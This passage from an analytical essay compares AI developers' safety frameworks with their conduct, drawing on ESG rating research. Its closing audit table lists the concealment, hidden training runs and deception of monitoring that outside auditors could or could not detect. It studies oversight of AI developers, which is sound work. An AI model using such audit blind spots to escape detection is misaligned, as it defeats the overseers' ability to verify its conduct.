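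The change of indicators is unlikely to explain the rise, at least since December, because the two that the institute added in 2026 are in a different domain. The timing of the rise is less certain. The grade could have peaked in the winter edition and fallen after February, in which case the panel did penalise Anthropic and comparing the two summer grades hides the drop.

OpenAI received a C+ for Safety Frameworks. At least one of the seven panellists, Sneha Revanur, had ample opportunity to know about the dispute over OpenAI's framework, because she is president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of it in February. None of the institute's recommendations to OpenAI mentions the dispute, though its advice on internal deployment touches the same subject. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether the dispute lowered the grade.

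### How little a handful of companies can prove

A defender of the ratings could point out that companies with fewer alleged breaches ranked higher. Anthropic has none, leaving out its revision because it broke no promise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have one each, and xAI has two. Both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's text-only scores rank the four companies in that order, with Anthropic first and xAI last.

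This is weaker evidence than it appears. The counts 0, 1, 1 and 2 can be distributed among four companies in 12 ways, and one of them agrees with the ranking, so a rating unrelated to conduct would match about 8% of the time. If Anthropic's revision counts as a departure, xAI is the only company that differs from the others, and such a rating would put xAI last one time in four. The AI Safety Index also counts incidents and other conduct, so some agreement between its overall grades and a company's record is built in.

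Including more companies can even reverse the result. Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, the three from companies accused of a breach average 23%, while the other nine average about 18%. On that comparison, companies with better-written frameworks were more likely to be accused of breaking them. Cohere, Naver and Magic have the lowest scores and none of these disputes, but their frameworks contain few commitments they could be accused of breaking, and the Midas Project concentrates on the major developers.

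The cases show that a company near the top of a text-based ranking can face a serious allegation of breach, and that a framework's grade can rise while a central commitment disappears. One example is enough to establish either point. The cases can't establish how often either happens, because the sample includes only breaches that were noticed at companies under scrutiny. It also mixes an undisputed missing document with a contested reading of a table, and a simple count would give them equal weight.

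## Whether ratings give companies a reason to polish their documents

Critics of document-based ratings also predict that companies graded on text will put their effort into text, so their frameworks will improve while their conduct stays the same or gets worse. The disputes over Grok, GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think can't test this, because a company's reasons for making a promise it later breaks may have nothing to do with ratings. An economic model of bonus pay is more useful, since it shows what would have to be true for the prediction to hold.

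### A model of the incentive

Suppose a company wants a higher score and can improve either its text or its practice. Let w_T and w_P be the shares of the score that depend on text and on practice, and let c_T and c_P be the cost of raising each from the worst mark to the best. Text is the cheaper source of points whenever

w_T ÷ c_T > w_P ÷ c_P.

SaferAI's ratings give practice no weight (w_P = 0), so better practice earns nothing until the company writes it into its framework. In the Future of Life Institute's index, stated policy makes up about 42% of the score if panellists weight the indicators in each domain equally. A company then gains more per unit of effort by improving its stated policy, as long as the same improvement in everything else takes more than 58 ÷ 42 ≈ 1.4 times as much effort. It almost certainly does, since a company can promise an uplift trial in one sentence but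 needs volunteers, supervisors and time to run one.

A company that earns the easiest points first doesn't necessarily spend less on safety as a result. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 when that would happen. In their model, an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results may neglect whatever the test leaves out. For AI companies, the equivalent of a flat wage would be having no published scores.

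The prediction that ratings will weaken companies' safety practices depends on four assumptions: companies care about their scores, polished text is easy to produce, raters can't see what companies do in practice, and writing takes effort away from practice. The third assumption is truer of some commitments than others. Raters can't see how a company guards its model weights, but anyone can notice a missing model card.

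The assumption that writing and practice compete is the hardest to test. Drafting a framework probably takes a handful of people, so it can't displace much testing, though it may take up the attention of managers who also decide how much testing to do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one company declined to take part because its team was too busy to prepare a report. But it also reports that companies developed internal transparency processes for the previous edition, which suggests that writing for a rater can improve how a company works. If writing and practice don't compete, polishing misleads people who rely on the rating without making the company's conduct worse.

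### Three rounds of the transparency index

The transparency index offers the best evidence on whether companies respond to a score, because its team has scored them three times and asked them directly for information. The index measures disclosure, so its team wants companies to publish new text. Its history still shows how readily companies will write something down when a rater asks.

| Round | Companies scored | Who gathered the evidence | Indicators | Average score | Top score |
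|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team, from public information | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the team | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies themselves, and the team for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

Low first-round scores left plenty of room to improve. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave Amazon nothing at all for disclosure about data, labour, computing power, training methods or risks. For the second round, the team asked 19 developers to report against the 100 indicators, and 14 did. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that they had not made public before. If each of those earned a point, the average without the new information would have been

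58 − 16.6 ≈ 41,

which is close to the 37 of the first round, although the companies were not all the same. Most of the rise therefore came from information that companies published because the index's team had asked for it.

Several companies added text that took little effort, merely clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data. Others disclosed information they had previously kept private, such as the amount of computation used for their flagship models. All eight developers scored in both rounds improved, by 19 points on average. The index's makers credit their own work only "in tandem with other interventions", which is fair, since they had no comparison group of unscored companies.

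In the third round the average fell to 41, and Wan and colleagues conclude that progress on transparency has "deteriorated". That is hard to establish from the averages because the team changed its method. It made several indicators stricter because companies were earning points for useless statements. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing a language model's capabilities as "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The team also began to score two Chinese companies, and both scored below average.

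Evidence apart from the averages also points to a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it didn't. The share of companies that submitted reports when the index's team contacted them fell from 74% to 30% (7 of 23). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left them to the index's team in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only 5, so a company that publishes enough elsewhere can lose little by not writing its own report.

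Companies can still raise their scores by putting effort into the index itself. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Some of that gap must reflect the kind of company that volunteers, and IBM's 95 raises the first average. The scoring process gives stronger evidence. After the team sent all 13 companies their first marks, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. That gain is almost a quarter of the final average, and it came mostly from a few weeks of emails and meetings.

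Such a rise can reflect new disclosures without showing that safety has improved, as with the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues, who checked the White House commitments, found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about weight security by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in their index now describe their safeguards against theft, and they attribute the improvement partly to disclosures that the index prompted. The two groups of companies differ, but the index does seem to have led companies to publish more. It doesn't measure whether their weights are safer.

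### How much companies care

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid particularly low rankings but have little reason to be highly transparent. If so, companies have a strong incentive to polish their documents when they rank near the bottom, and a weaker one once their ranking is respectable.

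Individual companies' scores fit that idea loosely. Amazon rose from 12 points in 2023 to 39 in 2025, and AI21 Labs from 25 to 66. Among the six companies scored in all three rounds, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI from second to fifth. But when scores depend partly on luck, low scorers tend to rise and high scorers to fall in later rounds, and the new indicators may also have changed the order.

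Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how much priority each company gives to transparency, but they think customers matter too. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so want to know how it was made. IBM advertises its models on this basis. Companies with such customers would have a commercial reason to publish even without an index.

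Safety frameworks differ from this case in what raters ask for. The index's team asks a company for a missing fact, which the company can supply in an afternoon if its lawyers agree. A rater of frameworks wants a commitment about future behaviour, which can be much harder to give.

### What text costs

Writing a framework now takes very little effort. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a ready-made policy for a hypothetical developer that follows the clauses of the EU Code of Practice and SB 53, and anyone may copy it without permission. METR does not recommend it as a good framework, and warns that the text is not state of the art and that the sample safeguards may be insufficient for the level of risk they accompany. The draft also has bracketed gaps where a company must justify its own choices, such as when it will test a model during training.

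A company that copied METR's draft text would be committing to test a model every time its effective computation doubles during development, and to reassess its most capable models in full at least every six months, with some exceptions. Copying these commitments takes a minute, but keeping them would require a permanent testing team. So the burden of adopting the text depends on whether the company expects somebody to hold it to what it wrote.

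SB 53 has given California a way to do that. Gallagher argues that its maximum fine of $1 million per violation does little to deter the largest developers. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) reported a rate equal to about $1 million every eight minutes. But a company that breaks its framework may face more serious consequences than the fine, such as having to answer subpoenas and defend itself in public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites other laws, but it alleges, among other things, that the company failed to follow its own internal policies.

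Before a company can be penalized for breaking a promise, somebody has to prove the breach, and vague wording makes that harder. A company needs specific promises to get a high mark from SaferAI, but one that worries about lawsuits or watchdogs will prefer vague ones. A cautious lawyer would conclude from the past year's disputes that vague wording is safer. xAI set a numerical limit on lying, and the Midas Project could show that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it. Google promised new evaluations after a "material" improvement, and nobody outside the company can show whether it kept that promise.

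Disclosure follows a similar pattern. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index publish evaluations of what their flagship models can do, but only four tested the models' risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, whereas reporting its risks could expose the developer to lawsuits from people those risks harm. They attribute the secrecy about training data partly to copyright cases against several developers. If companies could publish anything without consequences, they would have disclosed their models' risks and training data as readily as their capabilities.

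Legal exposure therefore weakens the case that companies will write impressive frameworks to please raters. It may also lead companies to promise less, which would make their frameworks harder to violate but no better for safety, and would lower their scores.

### G42's framework

G42 is the example that looks most like a company writing its framework to score well. It came third of twelve in SaferAI's ratings, and SaferAI had contributed to the process of writing G42's framework. A company that takes advice from the organisation that will rate it is almost certain to learn what earns a high score.

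Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and a sceptic can use their published reasons to check whether they treated G42 generously. But SaferAI's advice and marking may still rest on the same beliefs about good risk management, in which case even an impartial marker would favour frameworks that follow the advice.

G42 beat the median company by one point on identifying risks, one on analysing them, three on treating them and 18 on governance (38% to 20%). Almost all of its advantage comes from governance, where a company can borrow established arrangements from other industries, such as a risk committee or an annual audit, and describe them in a few sentences. Polishing would show up in the governance mark, but so would sincere advice from risk management specialists, who have the most to offer in that area.

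SaferAI's "peer ceiling" of 54%, one of its main findings, also depends partly on the marks it gave G42, a company it advised. Stelling and colleagues offer this ceiling as evidence that better frameworks are feasible. G42 earned 90% for its management risk committee, while the next best company got 25%. It also got the top mark for external audit.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from the others, or, as the researchers suggest, companies away from the frontier may be under less pressure to carry out their commitments, which makes ambitious documents easier to publish. For example, a company gives up nothing by promising to halt development at a dangerous threshold if it never builds a model that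 comes near it.

The same reasoning applies to one company over time. A strict promise becomes harder to keep as a company's models approach the threshold, so the company might publish an ambitious framework early and loosen it later. Stelling and colleagues, drawing on AI Lab Watch, describe a possible example. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded them on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework in August no longer included them. xAI may have had other reasons for removing the thresholds, but SaferAI rewards specific thresholds, so the removal is more consistent with the difficulty of keeping a promise than with a wish for higher marks.

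### Anthropic's two documents

Whether or not it intended to, Anthropic has limited its legal liability while keeping a detailed safety policy. It earned first place in SaferAI's ratings with that policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but SB 53 does not apply to it. The law applies to Anthropic's less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as having no binding safeguards, and California could fine the company for breaking that framework.

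SaferAI's preference for the more comprehensive document is reasonable, but it probably matters to the score. Risk treatment, which covers safeguards, is a quarter of the total, and Anthropic got 41% for it. If the compliance document earned nothing there and matched the policy on everything else, Anthropic would score

(26 + 21 + 0 + 49) ÷ 4 = 24%

instead of 34%, level with G42. The real result could be higher, since a non-binding safeguard still earns some credit, or lower, if the document is also thin elsewhere.

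Polishing for ratings doesn't explain how the two documents came about. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, more than a year before SaferAI's first ratings, so it can't have written that policy to score well in them. The law better explains the second document and why it is thin. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of treating legislation as an exercise in minimising its commitments. A more sympathetic reading is that no company would volunteer to be fined for breaking promises its competitors never made, and Gallagher herself says Anthropic's old policy failed because it bound Anthropic alone.

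Still, the arrangement weakens one defence of text-only ratings. SaferAI's researchers argue that detailed commitments expose a company to liability, which gives it a reason to mean them. Anthropic's detailed commitments are now in a different document from the one that creates liability under SB 53.

### Edits that lost marks

While Stelling and colleagues were still working on their ratings, two companies removed passages that earn marks. Companies writing for raters would not do this.

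| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Where the change cost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Would have outside red teams test its safeguards | "May" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications | Outside verification and audit |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement | Escalation and information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Threshold definition and risk tolerance |
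| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that might review decisions | "Appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

Google DeepMind had responded to SaferAI's July 2025 ratings by saying they did not take all of its safety work into account. But when it revised its framework in September, it removed details that SaferAI was rewarding. It also added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the extra risk with the risk competitors' models already pose, which lowered its score further. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal process, and neither company's edits came with a clear justification.

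OpenAI has also dropped text of this kind. An early version of its Preparedness Framework set up a dedicated workstream to look for new categories of risk, because the company thought its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. SaferAI's criteria reward such a process.

Google DeepMind's revision added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, and the company became the only one of the twelve to cover all four areas that SaferAI suggests. But Wan and colleagues connect that addition to the EU Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. SaferAI's criteria resemble parts of the Code, so a company that writes its framework to satisfy the regulator will also gain marks from SaferAI. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that the company was writing for the rater.

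The generally low scores also suggest that companies have less incentive to polish their documents than critics fear. The median framework scored 18%, even though SaferAI attached a specific suggestion for improvement to each of its 780 marks and competitors' best passages are public. Either companies don't care enough about the marks or they find the commitments too burdensome. However, companies had little time to use the full set of suggestions before the paper appeared, so the frameworks they have revised since then will be a fairer test.

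A company's own statement that a rating led it to change its framework would be better evidence than any of this. No company says so in the explanations that Gallagher or Stelling and colleagues report, though companies have little reason to admit it. The reasons they give concern other pressures. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, its chief scientist talked about competitors, and Karnofsky talked about the pressure to conclude that a model fell short of a threshold. OpenAI promised to rewrite its clause on misalignment safeguards after outsiders accused it of breaking that clause. This was ten months after its framework came out and well after SaferAI had given it one of the two highest scores.

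## What environmental and social ratings show

AI safety ratings are only a few years old and cover about a dozen companies, so researchers can't yet use them to tell whether grading documents improves conduct. Investors have used environmental and social ratings for much longer, and critics also complain that these ratings give companies credit for policies and reports regardless of what the companies do. Researchers can test that complaint against government records of pollution, fines and spills.

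### Why organisations adopt policies they don't follow

Organisational researchers call it policy-practice decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal policy without changing its daily practice. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt many formal structures because governments, professions or the public expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A school or hospital with the expected procedures looks legitimate, which brings it funding and protects it from criticism. But these procedures often suit the work badly, so the organisation maintains them for outsiders while letting staff work much as before. It also avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap. Nobody has to intend to deceive, because everyone involved assumes that the others are acting in good faith.

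Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a second kind of decoupling in 2012. In means-ends decoupling, an organisation follows its policy, but the policy has little effect on the result it is supposed to produce. They expected this to become more common as outside monitoring grew, since an organisation under scrutiny finds it harder to ignore its own rules. For example, an AI developer could run every test its framework required, on time, without lowering its risks if the tests couldn't detect the danger.

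A rating can also change the behaviour it measures. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder called this reactivity in a 2007 study of how American law schools responded to the annual ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools moved money towards whatever the ranking counted, such as scholarships for applicants with high admission-test scores. Some admitted weaker applicants as part-time students, whose scores the ranking left out. The ranking also reinforced itself, because it was partly based on a survey of lawyers and academics, many of whom knew the previous year's results. The economic model of bonus pay predicts the first two responses, but the schools responded so strongly because applicants took the ranking seriously, and even deans who thought it misleading couldn't ignore it.

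### The same certificate, used differently

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, allows a fairly direct test of decoupling. It requires an organisation to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and check its progress, but it sets no limits on emissions. An outside auditor certifies that the management system is in place, so a certificate is stronger evidence than a policy document alone.

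Aravind and Christmann (2011) examined how well certified organisations had implemented the standard. As Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports, they found that some had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems. The environmental results of these organisations did not differ significantly from those of firms that had never adopted the standard.

Managers who keep such a system up to date may be the kind who would have cut pollution anyway, so the standard itself may not deserve all the credit for the careful adopters' results. But an outsider who saw only the certificate could not have told careful adopters from careless ones. A reader of SaferAI's scores has the same difficulty with two companies that have written equally good frameworks.

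### Whether ratings predicted pollution

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel tested the ratings of KLD Research & Analytics, one of the oldest social rating agencies, in *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, a 2007 working paper that became a journal article in 2009. Companies had reason to care about KLD's opinion. When it dropped Coca-Cola from one of its stock indices in July 2006, the pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than 50 million of the company's shares.

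KLD gave each company 14 yes-or-no environmental marks, seven for "strengths" and seven for "concerns". Several concerns recorded harm, such as substantial emissions or recent fines. The strengths included programmes and management, such as a notably strong scheme for preventing pollution. The concerns therefore roughly graded a company's conduct and the strengths its stated efforts, although some strengths were for products or clean energy.

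The researchers studied 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003, a total of 3,831 company-years. They compared KLD's marks with official data on toxic emissions, penalties and major spills, adjusting for each company's size and industry. Because bad records tend to persist, they also repeated the comparison adjusting for each company's past record on the same outcome.

| Outcome | Average company | One more concern, ignoring its past record | One more concern, adjusting for its past record |
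|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | n/a | Almost three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | $2,040 a year | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Number of penalties | 1.06 a year | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

Investors could therefore learn something about a company's future conduct from its concerns. Strengths as a group did not predict any of these outcomes. Companies with KLD's mark for pollution prevention had slightly lower emissions and penalties, but the differences could have been due to chance. Among the marks for good management, only the one for well-run property, plant and equipment predicted a better outcome, which was fewer major spills. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns.

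Chatterji and colleagues caution that they measured only harms, so a strength might have shown up in something they didn't measure, such as a cleaner product. Their result is still evidence against giving credit for a prevention programme on the assumption that it prevents pollution.

The raters' judgement added little to the public record. A statistical model that used a company's past emissions, size and industry explained 83.1% of the variation in its emissions. Adding all 14 KLD marks raised this to 83.2%. The increase was statistically significant, but the rating would have told an investor with the emissions data almost nothing new. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that KLD should give much more weight to companies' records. They also cited research in fields such as medical diagnosis, where simple rules based on objective facts usually beat expert judgement.

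KLD also missed misconduct that was already public, so having evidence of practice available doesn't guarantee that a rater will use it well. Of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales, KLD had marked only 53% as having substantial emissions. Of the 35 with the highest penalties relative to sales, it had marked 49% as having regulatory problems. It did better with the largest polluters in absolute terms, marking 81% of them.

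### Credit for disclosing

Later ratings usually combine environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, and investment funds use them to choose companies. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared 147 self-labelled American ESG funds with 2,428 other funds run by the same managers in the same years, from 2010 to 2018. It checked the companies in each fund against a database of penalties for breaking federal laws.

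Of every $100 invested, ESG funds held about $2.60 more than other funds in companies penalised for at least one violation that year, and $3.80 more in companies with labour violations. They held $2.30 less in companies that had broken consumer protection laws. They held about the same in companies with environmental violations, though the environmental penalties were higher for the companies in ESG funds.

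These differences are modest and don't show that ESG funds seek out lawbreakers. The median labour penalty was under $20,000, so many of the violations were minor. The main comparison adjusts for each fund's mix of industries but not for company size, and a company with thousands of workplaces is more likely to break some rule in a given year. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with funds selecting companies that treat workers and the environment well.

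The ratings may explain this. ESG funds did hold companies with higher ESG scores, so they appear to have followed the ratings. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that violations did not lower companies' scores from two major raters. Scores rose with the amount of ESG information a company published. Companies that disclosed their carbon emissions scored higher than those that did not, but their scores did not vary with how much they emitted relative to revenue.

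The study found one label that did track conduct, the "low carbon" designation from the research firm Morningstar, which is based partly on companies' emissions. Funds with the label held companies with lower emissions relative to revenue, but they did no better than ordinary funds at avoiding companies with environmental violations. Basing the label partly on emissions made it informative about emissions, but not about companies' environmental conduct in general.

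Rajgopal and Raghunandan also studied corporate pledges and found no sign that companies claiming to act in their stakeholders' interests had changed their behaviour, according to Columbia Business School's *Do Corporate ESG Pledges Really Benefit Stakeholders?* (2024).

*Perceived Corporate Values* (Pegoraro, Rizzo and Zambrana, 2024) presents contrary evidence. It reports that investors put less money into ESG funds after companies held by those funds had legal trouble. The paper also uses investors' choices to measure how socially responsible they thought each company was. Companies that rose on this measure later had lower legal risk and lower returns, so ESG investors were giving up some profit to avoid lawbreakers. This doesn't directly contradict Raghunandan and Rajgopal, because investors can respond to a lawsuit that a rating ignores. But it suggests that people reacting to events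 may judge conduct better than a score built from disclosures.

### Size, and disagreement between raters

If scores reward disclosure, they should favour large companies, which have staff to produce it. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020) tested this with Thomson Reuters' ASSET4 ratings. They found that scores rose with a company's size, its resources for providing ESG data and the amount of data available about it. Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023), in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data*, found the bias persisted in the ratings that replaced ASSET4. The pattern also appears in *Evaluating ESG performance* (2024), a study of 4,525 American companies.

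These correlations don't prove that the scores are wrong. A large company may deserve its higher score because it can afford better equipment and so pollutes less per unit of output. Checking whether higher scores reflect better performance requires outcome data, like that used in the studies of penalties and emissions.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* that rating agencies disagreed more about a company when it disclosed more. They followed the same companies over time and also studied what happened when disclosure became compulsory at different times for different companies. The 2022 published version adds that raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies.

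A plausible reason is that raters can easily agree on whether a company has a policy, while deciding whether an accident rate is good requires judging what is normal in the industry and how much accidents matter. Christensen and colleagues regard disagreement among raters as a serious problem because it can mislead investors, but close agreement can also mislead them if the raters agree only because they have read the same policies.

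### Companies that improved after a poor rating

The best evidence that ratings can improve conduct comes from two of the researchers who found shortcomings in KLD's ratings. In *Shamed and Able*, Chatterji and Toffel (2007) used a natural experiment that arose when KLD began rating companies it had previously ignored. They compared how these companies and others behaved afterwards. The study covered nearly 600 American companies, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch news site on sustainable business. Chicago Booth Review (2015) reports that companies with poor ratings reduced their toxic emissions more than those with good ratings or none.

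In the published version, *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel argued that poorly rated companies would be especially likely to respond if improving was cheap or if they expected to gain more from it. Later research described in Chicago Booth Review found that rated companies cut their emissions more when more of their competitors were rated, and that some unrated companies cut theirs as well.

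These results contradict the strongest form of the critics' prediction, that companies respond to ratings only by improving their documents. What KLD was grading helps explain them. A company that KLD had marked down for substantial emissions could hardly remove that mark by rewriting its environmental policy. It had to emit less, or persuade KLD that it had, and KLD could check the claim against official data. The companies improved on something the rating partly measured. The law schools also improved on what their ranking measured, but those measures were often easier to manipulate than the quality of the teaching.

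### Which findings carry over to AI developers

The evidence that a company's past conduct is more informative than a rater's view of its management probably applies to AI developers too, at least in principle. A developer that missed its own testing deadlines last year seems more likely to miss them this year than one with a slightly vaguer framework. But the lesson is difficult to apply, because KLD's raters could look up every large company's emissions, whereas giving more weight to AI developers' known failures would partly penalise developers for being open about them.

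The problem of rewarding disclosure affects some AI safety ratings more than others. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to reward disclosure, so a high score for a company with poor practices is not an error. The study of the White House commitments is closer to the ESG scores, because it gave companies zeros where they disclosed nothing. SaferAI has less of this problem because it scores long but vague frameworks poorly. Company size doesn't explain its ranking either, since Amazon and Microsoft finished well behind the much smaller Anthropic and G42. SaferAI's weakness is more like that of KLD's strength ratings, because it gives marks for programmes without evidence that they work.

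Adding evidence of practice could make AI ratings agree less, as it did with ESG ratings. Another rater might weigh a lawsuit or a military contract differently from the Future of Life Institute's panellists. Readers might then take the closer agreement among text-based ratings as a sign of quality. But for judging conduct, ratings based on what companies do can be more useful than ratings based on what they write, even if raters disagree more about them.

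The finding that poorly rated companies improved applies least to ratings based only on documents. An AI developer can raise its SaferAI score just by making new commitments, and KLD's example doesn't show that the developer would keep them. According to KLD, investors had also put more than $10 billion into funds based on its ratings, and nothing comparable appears to depend on AI safety grades. If customers and investors don't act on the grades, companies may have little reason to improve their conduct or polish their documents.

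AI researchers also lack an equivalent of the pollution data. The emissions figures in these studies come from the Toxic Release Inventory, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Researchers still depend on such records. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026), a study of the companies that responsible investors favour, combines the inventory with the EPA's data on fines and pollution prevention. Companies report their own emissions to the inventory, but the law requires them to do so every year in a standard form. AI developers choose most of their own tests and how to report them, so two developers' results often can't be compared.

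Even with good records, researchers might not be able to tell whether AI ratings predict the severe harms that frameworks are meant to prevent, because those harms are rare. The KLD study had a mild version of this problem. It included two serious regulatory actions, denying a permit to handle hazardous waste and shutting down an offshore drilling site. In 98% of company-years, neither had occurred, and KLD's overall scores did not predict them. With so few cases, that result is weak evidence about whether the ratings were bad. Nobody has yet attributed a mass-casualty attack to a developer's failure to follow its framework, so AI ratings can't yet be tested against such events. Researchers would have to use more frequent events, such as late tests or failed safeguards, and assume that these have some connection with catastrophe.

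The number of companies is a further obstacle. Suppose researchers did have a reliable measure of adherence and wanted to know whether it rose with AI safety scores. With 588 companies, a correlation of about 0.08 would be enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With twelve, it would have to reach about 0.58, which means that the scores would explain

0.58² ≈ 34%

of the variation in adherence. A weaker but useful relationship would probably go undetected. Following the same companies for longer would help, but slowly. At twelve companies a year, matching the 3,831 company-years in the KLD study would take

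3,831 ÷ 12 ≈ 319 years.

Researchers also can't easily repeat the natural experiment that KLD's expansion provided. They would need similar unrated companies for comparison, and AI safety raters already cover nearly every developer of the most capable models.

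## Ways to make ratings count adherence

Raters of AI developers have no equivalent of the government pollution records, so they can't count adherence until somebody finds out what the companies did. Outsiders can do part of this from public information, and auditors with access to a company's records could do much more. Raters must then decide how to combine the findings with their scores for the text, and some obvious methods would reward a company for promising very little.

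### Grading adherence from outside

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, groups seven criteria into three categories. Effectiveness covers whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, adherence covers whether the company will follow it, and assurance covers whether outsiders can confirm both. The table lists the nine adherence indicators under their three criteria. Its last column is an inference, not part of the rubric.

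| Criterion | What the grader considers | What an outsider has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet, and whether the company has the skills and spends enough | What other companies have managed and the company's track record; spending is mostly private |
| Compliance | Who implements the framework, whether they have reasons to comply, whether the company monitors them, and who oversees the work | Mostly the framework itself |
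| Empowerment | Whether those people have the resources they need and enough independence from, for example, the product team | Resignations, leaks and press reports |

When outsiders grade this category, much of the grade again depends on what the company has written. They learn who oversees a framework mainly by reading it, and SaferAI already gives marks for oversight under governance. They know least about the indicators that would distinguish a working system from a well-described one, such as whether a safety team can resist the product team. The category's indicators also mostly help a grader predict whether a company will comply, rather than record whether it did.

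Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than 20, would grade each criterion. In a Delphi study, the experts would also see one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades, though they might defer to prominent participants instead of the best arguments. In an audit, the graders would see confidential information and could interview staff, which would help them grade all three adherence criteria. A rater could use a survey or a Delphi study now and publish a separate adherence grade, along with how much the experts disagreed. Even a rough grade would let readers distinguish a company that makes weak promises from one that experts expect to break strong promises.

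Gallagher describes Watchtower, the Midas Project's online dashboard, as tracking both changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. She sorts the cases by whether a company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. A rater should treat these differently, because changing a rule affects the text score and ignoring one affects adherence. How to score an alleged evasion depends on how the rater reads the clause.

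The record of changes is the more reliable part of the log. Anyone can compare two published versions of a framework, so a company can't hide a deletion. The record of violations is harder to turn into a score because it lists the promises a campaigning group believes companies broke, but not the ones they kept. For each allegation, a rater could publish the clause, the company's conduct, its reply and the rater's own verdict. The rater shouldn't treat an empty list as evidence of good conduct, because vague promises are hard to break.

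### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what outsiders could establish with access to a company. In the paper, an auditor checks a developer's safety claims using non-public information, and compares the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim, include two people from SaferAI and Robert Trager, who sits on the AI Safety Index panel. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

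| Level | What the auditor sees | Time | What it could find out about adherence | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, release decisions, past incidents; interviews with staff in several teams | Months | Whether the company followed its policy in the areas examined; selective reporting of tests | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
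| AAL-3 | All models and their inner workings, training data, internal safety communications, and major decisions as staff make them | Several years | Most corner-cutting and concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, the hardware, and facilities inspected without warning | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

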